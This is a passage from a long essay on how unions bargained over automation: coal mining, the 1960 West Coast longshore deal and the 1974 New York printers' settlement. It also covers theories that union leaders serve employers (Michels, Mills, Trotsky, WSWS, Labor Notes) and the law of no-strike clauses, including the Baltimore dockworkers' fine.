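In 1966 the union tried to bargain for the jobs themselves. Several Midwestern companies agreed to add helpers to machine crews, assign maintenance work at the mines to the union, and give laid-off miners first claim on vacancies at the same company's other mines in the district. The operators' association rejected these terms as too costly and too restrictive, and a walkout closed about half the industry's mines for two weeks. The final settlement brought higher pay and the first paid holidays. The Midwestern companies then replaced their own deal with the weaker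 one. The union won companywide seniority within each district in 1968, but by then the industry employed fewer than a third as many miners as in 1950.

### The West Coast docks, 1960

People on both sides of this argument often cite the longshoremen's agreement. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, led by Harry Bridges, had built up rules on how much a sling could carry, how many men worked in a ship's hold and how often they handled the same cargo. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that in 1957, after studying where shipping was heading, the union decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that these rules had given its members.

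The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change work methods and use labour-saving devices, provided the work was safe and there was no speed-up. The basic gang in the hold fell from the customary eight men to four. In return, the employers' association added $5m a year for five and a half years to the $1.5m already in a joint fund, for a total of $29m. Part of the money guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay each week to the permanent workforce, meaning longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered.

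The guarantee applied if the new methods reduced the hours of work but not if trade declined. It covered the current registered men "minus attrition", so it excluded casual workers and future recruits. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, and the employers would owe nothing more.

At first nobody needed the weekly guarantee. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours in 1966, up from 23.8 million in 1960. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, about $13m was left in the fund when the contract ended, and the union voted to pay bonuses of $1,200 to each of its 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next contract put $34.5m into the fund over five years, paid men up to $13,000 to retire, and dropped the weekly guarantee.

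The union had given up its insurance against lost work just before hours fell. As shipping moved to containers, hours dropped to 12.0 million by 1977, about half the 1960 figure, while Keesling's measure of general cargo nearly tripled. Dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 over pay, container work and a new guarantee. They won guaranteed pay of 36 hours a week for fully registered men, financed by a charge on container cargo.

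The payments look small beside the savings. Keesling estimates that employers saved nearly $4.1 billion in labour costs between 1960 and 1977, against about $63.5m in the funds of 1960 and 1966. The estimate is generous because it assumes that all the cargo of the 1970s would have been handled at 1960 productivity, when much of it would never have come at the old cost. It also leaves out what employers spent on equipment. The longshoremen also gained more than the funds. Labour cost per hour, a rough guide to their pay and benefits, rose from $4.13 to $15.53 over the period, while consumer prices about doubled. Still, the first two funds would be a modest price even if the true saving was a tenth of the estimate.

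Events after 1977 are harder for the pessimists to explain. Under the 1960 agreement, an employer could stop doing certain tasks on the dock, but it had to use longshoremen for any it still wanted done. The union thus kept its claim on the remaining work, and Pacific trade grew enormously. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 1997* (1998) lists 9,120 registered longshoremen, clerks and foremen, not far below the 10,000 longshoremen of 1966, though the two groups do not match exactly. Full-time registered members earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet 7* (2025).

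Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, took part in the 1960 talks and later wrote a book about the plan. Air Freight News quotes him as saying that the longshoremen suffered only a "temporary setback". He had reason to think well of a deal he helped negotiate, but the figures broadly support him on the registered men. The number of jobs is output divided by output per worker. On the docks, output eventually grew fast enough to make up for much of the rise in output per worker, but in coal it did not. A contract can reserve the remaining work for union members, but it has little influence on how much work there will be.

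### The New York printers, 1974

New York's newspaper printers resisted automation successfully for a long time. After a 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963, Typographical Union No. 6 and its president, Bertram Powers, obtained a veto over new automation equipment in 1965. Within months, Time's *Another Blackout in New York* reported that the publishers regretted agreeing to it. According to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*, Powers also demanded half the wage savings from a typesetting computer at the *New York Post*, and the paper's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine instead.

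The veto weakened once a newspaper could come out during a strike. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman about a photocomposition machine, which sets type on film instead of in metal. The salesman told him it could make union printers irrelevant. Eight months later the printers struck the *Daily News*, which was able to print two million papers a day without them. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports that the July 1974 settlement let the publishers automate typesetting and gave job security to 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, although it would, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*, "radically shrink" their local.

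The publishers paid a somewhat surprising amount, given that one of them could already print without the printers, but in return the contract freed them from the old restrictions. The guarantee also cost less than it appears to because, as in the example above, it belonged to the people on the list and not to their posts, so the cost fell with every retirement. The machines were cheap enough that waiting made sense. In July 1978 the *Times* printed its last issue set on Linotype machines, which cast type in hot metal.

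Printers at the *Washington Post* signed a similar lifetime guarantee in 1974, when the paper employed about 1,000 of them. The postal workers' union says the contract recognised the "inevitable disappearance" of the craft (APWU 2003). At the end of 1986 the printers' national union merged into the Communications Workers of America, which now represents ZeniMax's testers.

The New York printers probably got the best deal of the three groups for people who already held the jobs, and they delayed the machines longest. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* dates the first plan for computerised typesetting at the *Times* to 1964, so the change took fourteen years. That was long enough for a printer who was 50 in 1964 to finish a career, but the settlement offered nothing to a teenager hoping to follow a parent into the trade.

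### Whether resistance costs everyone else

Some economists go further and argue that even a successful defence of jobs is a mistake, because it harms other people. If a union makes a firm keep workers it does not need, the firm charges more for its products, invests less, and hires fewer people later. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, warns that "big wins" at the bargaining table often lead to slower job growth and fewer openings for present and future workers.

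The objection depends partly on whether automation makes workers in general better off, and there is some evidence that it has. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, conclude that further automation should raise wages in the United States and the eleven other industrial countries they studied, even as it reduces labour's share of national income. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. If they are right, a union that blocks machines protects its members partly at the expense of other workers' pay. But their model concerns the general level of wages in a competitive economy, and a miner who lost his job at 50 in 1954 may have seen none of the gain. They also expect serious social and political difficulties.

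Evidence on individual firms is less one-sided than the textbook argument. Belman and Block point out that standard models assume the firm is already as efficient as it can be, so a union can do little except make it less efficient. They counted more than 60 published articles on American unions and company performance, and whether unions help or hurt performance was still in dispute.

Unions can fairly answer the efficiency objection by pointing out that the miners and longshoremen did not block the machines. The average price of coal was slightly lower in 1960 than in 1950, despite the large pay rises, and the labour cost of moving a ton of general cargo on the West Coast fell from $4.94 in 1960 to $3.31 in 1977. The employers have also praised the arrangement. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles that technology had let ports grow larger and more productive,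 "benefitting all sides". The objection is stronger against the printers' veto of 1965, which kept a working computer out of the *Post*. Even the Newspaper Guild, the reporters' union, worried that Powers's campaign would hurt its own members if papers closed.

A newer reply is that firms left to themselves automate too much. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving (the wage minus the cost of AI, w − c), while the loss of that worker's spending falls largely on other firms. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for firms as a group. Lower wages reduce the saving and slow automation, but they do not remove the excess, and if wages fall close to the cost of AI, the remaining workers earn little more than it costs to replace them. This is a theoretical result, and a union would find it hard to use when bargaining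 with one employer, because a firm that keeps its staff bears the cost itself while its competitors benefit from what those workers spend.

Settlements like these also affect people who took no part in negotiating them. The owners of a small coal company alleged in court that the mine workers' union and the large operators had agreed to impose the 1950 terms on every mine, whether or not it could afford them, in order to drive out the small ones. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it makes such an agreement. The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on another point.

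Justice Arthur Goldberg, a former union lawyer, thought judges should not second-guess the union's choice. In a companion case, *Local Union No. 189 v. Jewel Tea Co*, he wrote that the mine workers had openly preferred a smaller workforce on high wages to a larger one on low wages, and that the union welcomed automation as long as its members shared the benefits. He meant this as a defence of the union, but it also means that its leaders knowingly accepted the loss of jobs after 1950.

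## The case that union leaders serve employers

Justice Goldberg defended the mine workers' leaders for preferring a smaller workforce with high wages. Many critics on the left would call that choice a betrayal. They believe union leaders often act in employers' interest rather than members', a claim known as capture. But the word can mean several things, and critics often use evidence of one as proof of another.

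The simplest form of capture is bribery. A company pays a union official, or hires the official's relatives, and gets a cheap contract in return. American law has treated most such payments as a crime since 1947. Even campaigners against union corruption do not generally think most leaders behave this way. Benson (1980), in *Divided Soul of Labor Leadership*, wrote that most leaders would opt for a clean movement "if they could choose at leisure". He was trying to explain why the AFL-CIO had abandoned its campaign against corruption by 1959, after expelling the Teamsters and adopting ethics codes.

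Leaders may also share management's outlook without taking any money. An official who believes that whatever helps the firm helps its workers will judge an automation plan much as a manager would. These critics have in mind language like that in the Machinists' 2012 contract, which commits the union to "seeking out new technologies".

The last meaning of capture concerns the office, not the person who holds it. A union official needs an employer that can afford to pay and a contract that both sides keep, because the union's income and legal safety depend on them. Even an honest official who dislikes the company will feel this pressure, and so will any successor.

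### Michels and the official nobody can replace

The German sociologist Robert Michels had been an active member of the Social Democratic Party before he published *Political Parties* in 1911. He drew most of his examples from that party but meant his argument to cover trade unions too.

Michels argues, in extracts reprinted as *Oligarchy*, that workers can resist employers only together, so they need an organisation. Ten thousand people cannot settle its daily business in a meeting, so they have to appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

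These controls fail as the work gets harder. Negotiating and reading the law take skills that most members lack, so the movement starts to train its officials. The German socialists' school in Berlin had 141 students in 1910–11. Of these, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Once trained officials run a union, its members cannot easily dismiss them, because nobody else knows how to do the job.

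Michels thought leaders' power came mainly from being indispensable. A leader who meets opposition can threaten to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a dispute with their members over a general strike, and the voters returned all but three. Members keep the right to remove their leaders, but when they seem to use it, a rival group of would-be leaders is usually behind the revolt. Michels stated his conclusion as a law, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," meaning that every organization comes to be ruled by a few.

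Some of Michels's reasoning has aged badly, such as his claims that the masses suffered from an "incurable incompetence" and that Germans had a special taste for obedience. He also thought education could weaken the tendency toward oligarchy, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a law. *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accepts that there is "at least a tendency" for full-time officials to dominate large parties, and that workers who become officials typically stop being working class.

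A union's AI negotiator fits his description fairly well. Few members can judge whether a clause on automated scoring is any good, and many in Equitable Growth's survey did not know what their contract contained.

Michels argued that leaders become independent of their members. Even if he was right, this does not show that they serve employers, because a leader whom members cannot remove could either betray them to the employer or lead them into a strike they do not want. The argument for capture must also explain why leaders would want what employers want. Michels gave only a partial explanation, that established leaders become conservative to protect their positions.

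### Mills on contracts and discipline

C. Wright Mills, an American sociologist who directed a labour research division at Columbia University, gave a stronger reason. His book *The New Men of Power* (1948) drew on questionnaires completed by union officials. *Which Side Are They On?* (Leier, 1991), a survey of the debate over union officials, summarises his reasoning.

Mills thought unions were at odds with employers whether or not their leaders knew it, since each gain in pay or control limits what owners can do with their property. But leaders also want their unions to survive, so they promise stability in return for recognition, automatic collection of dues, a grievance procedure and higher wages. Members are then forbidden to stop work while the contract lasts, and a court can hold the union responsible if they do. Officials who want to avoid fines or jail therefore have to get their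 own members back to work, as managers used to do.

Schapiro's *An Analysis of Union Leaders' Role* (1949) quotes Mills's statement in the book that the labour leader "organizes discontent and then he sits on it". This argument is mainly about the leader's office, but Mills also made one about leaders' outlook. Barratt's *C. Wright Mills and the Theorists of Power* explains that Mills feared "sophisticated conservatives" in business and government, who preferred working with unions to breaking them. They offered recognition and money, and in return they wanted leaders to help keep the members in line. They called this "cooperation", and Mills thought many leaders believed them.

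Mills also expected the government to take over some of the employer's role. Draper's review of the book, *The New Men of Power* (1948), quotes Mills's warning that the state "increasingly appropriates the aims of the employer" for the sake of stability at home and security abroad. Mills's remedy was a new kind of union officer, the "union-made intellectual", who would combine experience of union fights with wider political ideas. By the end of the 1940s he had largely lost hope in this remedy.

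Leier's claim that every contract left the employer all rights it did not mention goes too far for the United States while *Endurance* stands. Schapiro agreed with much of the book but complained that it lacked concrete cases from inside the unions. Questionnaires can show what officials believe, but not whether those beliefs led them to sign worse contracts.

Stan Weir, an American labour activist, argued that employers in the 1930s and 1940s accepted unions after wildcat strikes had destroyed management's authority on the shop floor, and then relied on union leaders to restore order. Leier considers this overstated because employers had no common plan. Ford held out against the union for three years after the other car makers had settled, and the smaller steel companies fought the steelworkers' union to a stalemate.

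Richard Hyman, a British scholar of industrial relations, makes a more careful argument that doesn't assume a conspiracy. Union officials meet the same managers year after year, and both sides benefit when each keeps its word. Officials also feel responsible for the union's survival, so they avoid fights that could destroy it. Because members chose them for their expertise, they tend to prefer problems that experts can solve to those that need a mass walkout. Hyman persuasively explains why an official might settle too early. He also makes clear that the same pressures act on unpaid workplace representatives, however militant.

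### Trotsky's unfinished notes

Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary, left rough notes on trade unions when he died in 1940. In them, Trotsky (1941) argued that a union can play firms against one another where many compete, but not where a few trusts and banks dominate and have close ties to the government. There, a union that accepts private ownership has to compete for the government's help, so its officials try to show the state how reliable they are, above all in wartime. Trotsky thought money mattered too, since officials and a layer of better-paid workers live on a "crumb" of the profits, but he saw it as a steady income and not as a bribe.

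He expected this arrangement to break down. Big business would demand that union officials police the workers for it, and would replace those who refused with fascists. He concluded that unions seeking only reforms could not stay independent. In his view, a union could do so only if it set out to overthrow capitalism and followed the leadership of the Fourth International, his own movement.

Miners and longshoremen won large pay rises under ordinary contracts in the three decades after Trotsky wrote that conditions left no room for "any serious and lasting reforms", which is evidence against his claim. He was more accurate about unions' dependence on the state. How far an American union can insist on bargaining over new software depends partly on who sits on the National Labor Relations Board, which gives union leaders a strong reason to build ties with politicians.

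Even so, Trotsky told his followers to work inside the unions, including the worst of them. He wrote that a group that turned its back on the unions because it disliked their leaders deserved to perish.

### Organising outside the officials' control

The best-known present-day version of the argument comes from the World Socialist Web Site (WSWS), part of one branch of the Trotskyist movement. WSWS's *2025*, an editorial on that year's layoffs, accuses union officials of accepting a company's supposed right to cut jobs, limiting their response to severance and early retirement, and suppressing any fight by the workers themselves. WSWS's *Wall Street Journal announces the era of the "mega layoff"* attributes these "betrayals" to the officials' nationalism and their acceptance of capitalist property. The site does not see bribery as the main cause. On this view, any genuine defence of jobs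 soon raises the question of who holds power, so officials who want to avoid that question will not defend jobs.

The World Socialist Web Site (WSWS) wants more than a better contract. Its article *Latest round of tech layoffs at Microsoft and Meta* demands guaranteed employment, a shorter working week without loss of pay, workers' control over new technology, and public ownership of the large technology firms. The site rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to give workers seats on company boards, as in Germany, because it believes German union officials use their seats to help enforce layoffs.

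The WSWS supports the International Workers Alliance of Rank-and-File Committees, a network of workers' groups. Its *The International Workers Alliance of Rank-and-File Committees* describes these groups as controlled by workers and independent of "pro-corporate trade union bureaucracies". It says the interests of the union apparatus, like those of managers and politicians, differ from the workers'. The emphasis has shifted since Trotsky's 1938 platform, *The Transitional Program*, which called for active work in mass unions "for the purpose of strengthening them". But the platform also allowed for independent committees and for a break with union officials where necessary.

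The charge that unions bargain only over severance fits ZeniMax fairly well, though the Communications Workers have also challenged Microsoft's right to decide some of the cuts alone. It does not fit Commonwealth Bank, where the union disputed the redundancies themselves. American law often lets unions bargain only over the effects of a decision, not the decision itself. WSWS would probably answer that unions give in to employers by accepting this limit.

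The strictness of the site's standard is a bigger problem. If accepting private ownership is enough to make a leader an agent of the employers, nearly every union official in the United States is one, including those who win long strikes, and readers cannot use the label to tell a good contract from a bad one. The "mega layoff" editorial condemns as sellouts two agreements that averted strikes by 80,000 school workers in Los Angeles and 34,000 doormen in New York, but it does not estimate what either strike would have won.

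### Reforming the unions from within

Labor Notes, an American magazine and training network for union activists, shares some of these complaints but wants to change unions rather than bypass them. Kim Moody, a labour writer who helped found it, has long argued that activists should organise in the workplace to pressure officials or replace them. Labor Notes' *Democracy Is Power* points out that members of even a highly bureaucratic union have ways to reform it, whereas a corporation makes "not even a pretense of democracy".

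Labor Notes' *Four Union Strategies to Fight on A.I.* says that car makers have promised automation by robots in every decade since the late 1940s, and that the top officers of the United Auto Workers "generally gave up the fight". By its account, however, most of the jobs were lost to faster work, compulsory overtime and outsourcing. If so, the officers were wrong to treat the losses as an unavoidable result of progress, and could have resisted more of them. Their outlook and lack of knowledge would explain that failure without bribery.

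The magazine also gives examples of what it thinks officers should have done. Mike Parker, a car-plant electrician and another of its founders, tracked the companies' plans for robots in the 1970s and 1980s and developed union training on the new equipment. When managers said that only non-union specialists could install and maintain it, he and his co-workers often won the work. During the rebuilding of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, contractors argued that no local union welders were certified on the huge new welding machines. The Pile Drivers' union in Oakland bought a machine, trained its members on it, and got the job. Both examples involve winning new work for union members, which is easier than saving work that a machine has taken over.

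Labor Notes also criticises the West Coast dock agreement, though it wrongly describes the job guarantee as indefinite. Its main argument is that because only the top tier of longshoremen had the guarantee, they and their officers felt little urgency about following the containers inland and organising the warehouses there. Peter Olney, who later joined the union as a lead organiser, said that this work "fell by the wayside". A union can lose jobs this way when its leaders look after only their existing members, even if none of them serve the employer.

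### What can be said for the leaders

The usual defence is that members elect their leaders and can vote them out. Leier, who believes that a labour bureaucracy exists, concedes that most union officials win office under more democratic rules than politicians do. In the United States, the Landrum-Griffin Act of 1959 also gives members rights inside their unions, and Strikewave's *In Search of Union Democracy* traces part of the act to a civil-liberties campaign of the 1940s. The historian Jonathan Zeitlin argues that leaders must keep winning their members' loyalty, and that no clear line separates leaders from members.

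Leier replies that consent is different from control, since even dictators need some consent. An official can speed up one member's grievance and neglect another's, hand out staff jobs, and decide what information members see before they vote. This objection is fair, but like Michels's argument it is mostly about power. It shows how leaders could get away with serving the employer, but not whether they want to.

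Another reply is that leaders give members what they ask for. Bok and Dunlop, Harvard professors of law and economics, argued in *Labor and the American Community* (1970) that members often want money more than control. Barratt reports that Mills himself thought members saw their unions in mainly "pecuniary and instrumental" terms. Leier cites oral histories in which many members of the industrial unions of the 1930s wanted better pay, not a revolution, and followed Communist organisers because they were good tacticians. In Britain, local union councils pressed the railway union's executive to bargain nationally, although the critics' theory predicts that they would resist it.

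Leier adds that members can make leaders cautious even when employers haven't captured them, because the safest way to stay in office is to offend as few members as possible. Challengers from the right, unlike those from the left, can expect help from employers and the government, so leaders will guard against them first.

The New York printers' lopsided vote in 1974 and the longshoremen's choice of bonuses suggest that members often prefer money, although they can only vote on the offer in front of them. Deals like these mostly hurt people who were not yet members and had no vote, so a leader who faithfully serves current members could sign the same contract as one who serves the employer.

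A weak bargaining position can also look like betrayal from the outside. When a machine is cheap enough, the most a leader can get is a payment for members. Leaders usually know better than members how long the strike fund will last and whether the firm can run without its workers, but they cannot always tell members because the employer would hear it too. Leaders also have a selfish reason to save jobs, since laid-off workers stop paying dues. The critics' best answer is that leaders are partly responsible for the weakness, because a union that never prepares for a strike cannot win one.

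### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the union at the call centre accepts the loss of 240 of the 300 jobs there in return for generous severance. Its president may have taken a bribe, may believe the firm cannot compete without the software, or may fear that a long strike would bankrupt the union. It is also possible that no better deal was available. The contract would look the same in each case, so testing these explanations means looking at what happens elsewhere or afterwards.

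| Explanation | What should follow if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers buy leaders | Weak terms cluster in unions where money changed hands, and improve at the same employer after the officials go | Honest unions sign equally weak contracts in similar conditions |
| Leaders share management's outlook | Officials' views on automation are closer to managers' than to members', and leaders with other beliefs win different terms | A change of leadership makes no difference to the terms |
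| The office makes leaders cautious | Militants grow more cautious the longer they serve, especially where a strike endangers the union's funds or the employer's survival | Long-serving officials are as ready to fight as new ones |
| The union is weak | Terms depend on how well the firm can run without its workers, whoever leads the union | Strikes and rejected contracts regularly bring much better terms |

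Rejected contracts are probably the most useful evidence. When members vote down a deal that their leaders recommended, the next offer gives some idea of how much more the leaders could have won. The test is imperfect because members are more likely to reject a deal when they have reason to think the employer can pay more. Even a much better second offer would not show whether the leaders had been corrupt, timid or mistaken.

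The critics' remedies also lead to different predictions. Reform groups such as Teamsters for a Democratic Union argue that more democracy makes a union more militant, so unions whose members have more control should strike more readily and win stronger limits on new technology. If Hyman is right, the gain will fade as the reformers settle into office. If WSWS is right, electing better officers will not protect jobs for long unless they challenge the employer's ownership, and committees outside the officials' control should do better than reformed unions facing the same employers. If Bok and Dunlop are right, members who gain more control over their union will mostly use that control to ask for more money.

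## What a no-strike clause gives up

Nearly every American union promises not to strike during its contract in return for arbitration, a promise that worried Mills. The exchange is reasonably fair when the contract covers the dispute, such as whether a manager had good cause to fire someone. It is much less fair when an employer brings in technology the contract does not mention, because the arbitrator has little to enforce and the union usually still cannot strike.

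Labor Notes' guide for negotiators, *No-Strike Clauses* (2023), cites a survey by the publisher Bureau of National Affairs that found the clause in 94% of contracts. That figure may be old, since the publisher's best-known survey of contract terms last appeared in 1995, according to an Eastern Michigan University library guide. A private 1956 survey, cited in the article *The Supreme Court and Labor Arbitration*, found no-strike clauses in 89% of contracts and arbitration in 91%. The clause has probably not become much rarer since these surveys, because employers ask for it in almost every first contract.

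A typical no-strike clause bans strikes, slowdowns and sickouts until the contract expires. If workers strike anyway, the employer can fire them, sue the union for damages and perhaps cancel the whole agreement. American unions are not legally required to accept the clause, and they may strike to keep it out of the contract. French workers cannot give up the right to strike by contract.

### How the promise became enforceable

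Section 301 of the Taft-Hartley Act, passed in 1947, lets employers and unions sue each other in federal court for breaking a contract. A union that loses pays out of its own funds, and the U.S. Supreme Court has since held that employers cannot sue individual members for damages over a broken no-strike promise. The Senate committee behind the bill thought the main thing an employer gets from a union contract is "assurance of uninterrupted operation", and it saw little reason for employers to sign without a way to enforce that.

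A union won the first big case under Section 301, *Textile Workers Union v. Lincoln Mills* (1957). The employer had promised arbitration and then refused to arbitrate grievances about workloads. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges could order it to arbitrate, and called the promise to arbitrate the "quid pro quo" for the promise not to strike. By then the mill had closed, so an arbitrator could still award back pay for the heavier workloads but could no longer reduce them.

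In *Teamsters Local v. Lucas Flour Co* (1962), the same reasoning cost a union money. The company had dismissed a worker after he drove a new forklift off a loading platform onto railway tracks, and the union struck for eight days to get him back. The contract sent such disputes to binding arbitration but did not forbid strikes over them. The Court held that the arbitration clause implied a promise not to strike, but only over disputes that the parties had agreed to arbitrate, and it upheld damages of $6,501.60. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, said the Court had found this promise "out of clear air". He pointed out that the contract did forbid stoppages over a different kind of dispute, so the parties knew how to write a ban when they wanted one.

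Employers could now collect damages, but it was unclear whether they could get a strike stopped. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 had barred federal courts from issuing injunctions, or orders to stop, in most labour disputes, and later in 1962 the Court held that this covered strikes in breach of contract too. It reversed itself in *Boys Markets, Inc. v. Retail Clerks Union, Local 770* (1970). In that case, a supermarket supervisor and some staff from outside the bargaining unit had rearranged a frozen food display. The union wanted its own members to empty and restock the cases, and it struck when the company refused. The Court reasoned that damages paid long afterwards are no substitute for ending a strike immediately, and that employers would stop agreeing to arbitration if they could not get an injunction.

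A judge may issue such an order only if the contract requires both sides to arbitrate the dispute and the employer is ordered to do so. The employer must also show that the strike is causing harm that money cannot repair, and that it would suffer more without the order than the union would with it. TradeWinds reported that a federal judge kept workers on the job at the port of Baltimore after an apparent walkout shut a terminal.

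*Buffalo Forge Co. v. United Steelworkers of America* (1976) limited judges' power to enforce no-strike clauses. Office staff at a manufacturer struck for their first contract, and production workers, whose own contract had a no-strike clause, refused to cross the picket line. The Court held, five to four, that a judge could not order the production workers back before an arbitrator had decided whether the clause covered sympathy strikes. The production workers had no grievance of their own, so they were not avoiding arbitration. The majority also worried that if judges could act first in such a case, they could block any alleged breach of a contract before the arbitrator had heard it.

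That worry also applies to breaches by the employer, which matters for unions facing new technology. A union that thinks a software rollout breaks its contract normally has to file a grievance and wait while the software runs. Judges sometimes make an exception. In 1976, a federal appeals court stopped Lever Brothers from moving soap production out of its Baltimore plant until an arbitrator had ruled, because the jobs would otherwise have been gone before the ruling. To get such an order, a union needs a contract term that the employer's action arguably breaks.

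*Lucas Flour* implies a ban on strikes only where an arbitrator can decide the dispute, but most unions sign a written ban that covers every dispute. If the contract does not mention AI, an arbitrator has no clause to apply, yet the written ban still holds. Labor Notes advises unions to limit the ban to matters that can go through the grievance procedure. With that wording, the union in the call centre could strike over software that the contract did not cover.

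### The Baltimore dockworkers' fine

Local 333 of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) is the largest dockworkers' union in the port of Baltimore. In 2013, a newly signed master contract set wages and other terms for container work at all the East Coast ports, but Baltimore's local contract was still under negotiation. According to NCC Washington Report (2013), Baltimore was the only East Coast port without a local deal when Local 333's members walked out that October.

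The strike lasted three days. An arbitrator ruled that it broke the no-strike clause in the master contract, even though the dispute was about the local contract. The local's vice-president, Aaron Barnett, told The Militant (2013), a socialist newspaper, that the arbitrator would have allowed a strike over "local" issues but did not say what those were. The arbitrator then ordered the local to pay the employers $3.8m, as CBS News' *Longshoremen Told To Pay $3.8 Million For Strike* reported. The local had about 1,100 members, so this was roughly $3,450 per member.

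The local did not pay. Its members also voted 416 to 140 to reject an offer the employers had called final, according to MarineLink's *Longshoremen Reject Port Contract*. In July 2014 the employers sued to collect the money. That summer the local's board admitted more than 500 new members without the vote its bylaws required, and in December the ILA's national leadership suspended the local's officers and appointed a trustee, Wilbert Rowell, to run it.

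Rowell struck about 500 people off the membership rolls and brought a new contract to a vote in March 2015. It passed by a few votes, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Longshoremen Approve Contract* (2015), and it raised wages, reserved all the jobs for ILA members and forgave the $3.8m. The ousted president, Riker McKenzie, and more than 80 of the people struck off had sued, claiming that the ILA removed them to force the deal through, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement of Reasons* (2016) found the takeover lawful. When the local held elections again that June, McKenzie lost by 382 votes to 305, according to Transport Topics' *Baltimore Longshoremen Elect New Leaders to Retake Control of Union*.

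The employers never collected the fine, but it gave them something to trade for a contract that members had been refusing. It is harder to judge whether the national union was acting for the employers. The vote was so close that the 500 people removed could have changed the result, which supports McKenzie's case. But the board had added those people just before a contract vote and an election of officers, so removing them may have undone an attempt to stack the votes rather than been one.

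*Baltimore ILA Tops Bow to Arbitrator, End Strike* (2013), an article in the Trotskyist paper Workers Vanguard, accused the local's leaders of giving in. But the national leaders disliked the clause too. Dennis Daggett, the ILA's chief negotiator, told its 2023 convention that local management "hides behind the no-strike clause", according to S&P Global (2023). The ILA had asked its ports to settle their local terms before the next master contract, so that no port would again have to bargain alone under a ban on strikes.

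### Whether the clause makes officers police their members

The contract in *Buffalo Forge* is good evidence for Mills's view. The union promised not to strike and to "use its influence to see that work stoppages are prevented". Its officers would escape discipline if they tried to stop a strike and failed. An officer under such a clause has a personal reason to be seen telling members to go back to work, whatever the merits of their complaint.

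The historian Nelson Lichtenstein traced this role to the Second World War in *Labor's War at Home* (1982). Union leaders pledged not to strike during the war, and the government's War Labor Board rewarded them with rules that kept members paying dues for the life of each contract. Many members struck anyway as prices rose and grievances piled up, and officers had to get them back to work. After the war, many leaders made similar promises in ordinary contracts. Labor Notes suggests that they were "seduced by the experience of 'labor peace'".

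*The Post-War Paradigm in American Labor Law* (1981), by the legal scholar Katherine Stone, criticised the theory behind the arbitration cases. Judges and law professors, she wrote, pictured the workplace as a small democracy in which management and the union make the laws together and the arbitrator is the judge. Stone objected that this picture assumes two sides of equal power. When a company adopts new software, for example, management decides to buy it and installs it, and the union files a complaint afterwards.

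The journalist Hamilton Nolan, quoted by Labor Notes, worked at one company under two successive contracts. The first had no no-strike clause, and managers negotiated over problems because they knew the staff would walk out. The second had one, and the company's new owners "proceeded to treat the union with disdain". His account is weak evidence because the owners changed along with the contract.

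Defenders of the exchange point first to what strikers lose. Welsch's co-workers gave up eight days' work and left their union owing damages, and about five months later the arbitrators upheld his dismissal. Had they gone straight to arbitration, they would have got the same ruling without the strike or the damages. A union can also win through arbitration when it could never win a strike, either because the issue affects one person or because the members would not walk out over it. The reporters at Politico got AI tools dismantled through arbitration, which depends on the contract's terms rather than on how long anyone can go without pay.

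The majority in *Boys Markets* added that an order to end a strike only holds a union to a promise it freely made. The Court quoted neutral members of a lawyers' committee, who said that the union loses no workable way to press its claim, because an impartial tribunal will hear it. Black also thought settlement by arbitration desirable and objected only to imposing it on a union that had not agreed to it.

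I think the defenders are right about grievances and the critics are right about most new technology, because the committee's point holds only "where the underlying dispute is arbitrable". If a contract requires 90 days' notice of new software, the union can take a violation to an arbitrator, so it has lost little by promising not to strike. Without such a clause, the union has promised to keep working through a change that it can't challenge before any tribunal.

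### Contracts that leave room to strike

Some unions have kept part of the right. Labor Notes gives several examples:

- General Electric's contract with one of its unions has long allowed a strike over any grievance that the two sides cannot resolve.
- UPS drivers in the Teamsters' Central Region can strike over a grievance that is still open after the final step, which involves the company's president of labour relations.
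- Freight drivers can strike if an employer ignores a grievance committee's final decision.
- West Coast longshoremen can refuse work that they believe in good faith to be unsafe, or that is "onerous".

The right to strike during a contract is difficult to keep. The United Electrical Workers had this right at a locomotive plant in Erie, Pennsylvania, but had to accept major limits on it in 2019 after General Electric transferred the plant to Wabtec. Unresolved grievances then piled up.

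Another method is a reopener clause, which lets either side restart talks on a named subject before the contract expires. The subject is usually pay and the trigger is usually a date, but the trigger could also be the purchase of software that would replace more than a certain number of people. In *NLRB v. Lion Oil* (1957), the Supreme Court held that workers could lawfully strike for changes to a contract still in force once it had reached the date after which either side could seek amendments. If the no-strike clause still applies during the new talks, however, the union can propose terms but can't strike if the employer refuses them. To have more leverage, the union needs a contract that lifts the strike ban for that subject or lets an arbitrator set the new terms if talks fail.

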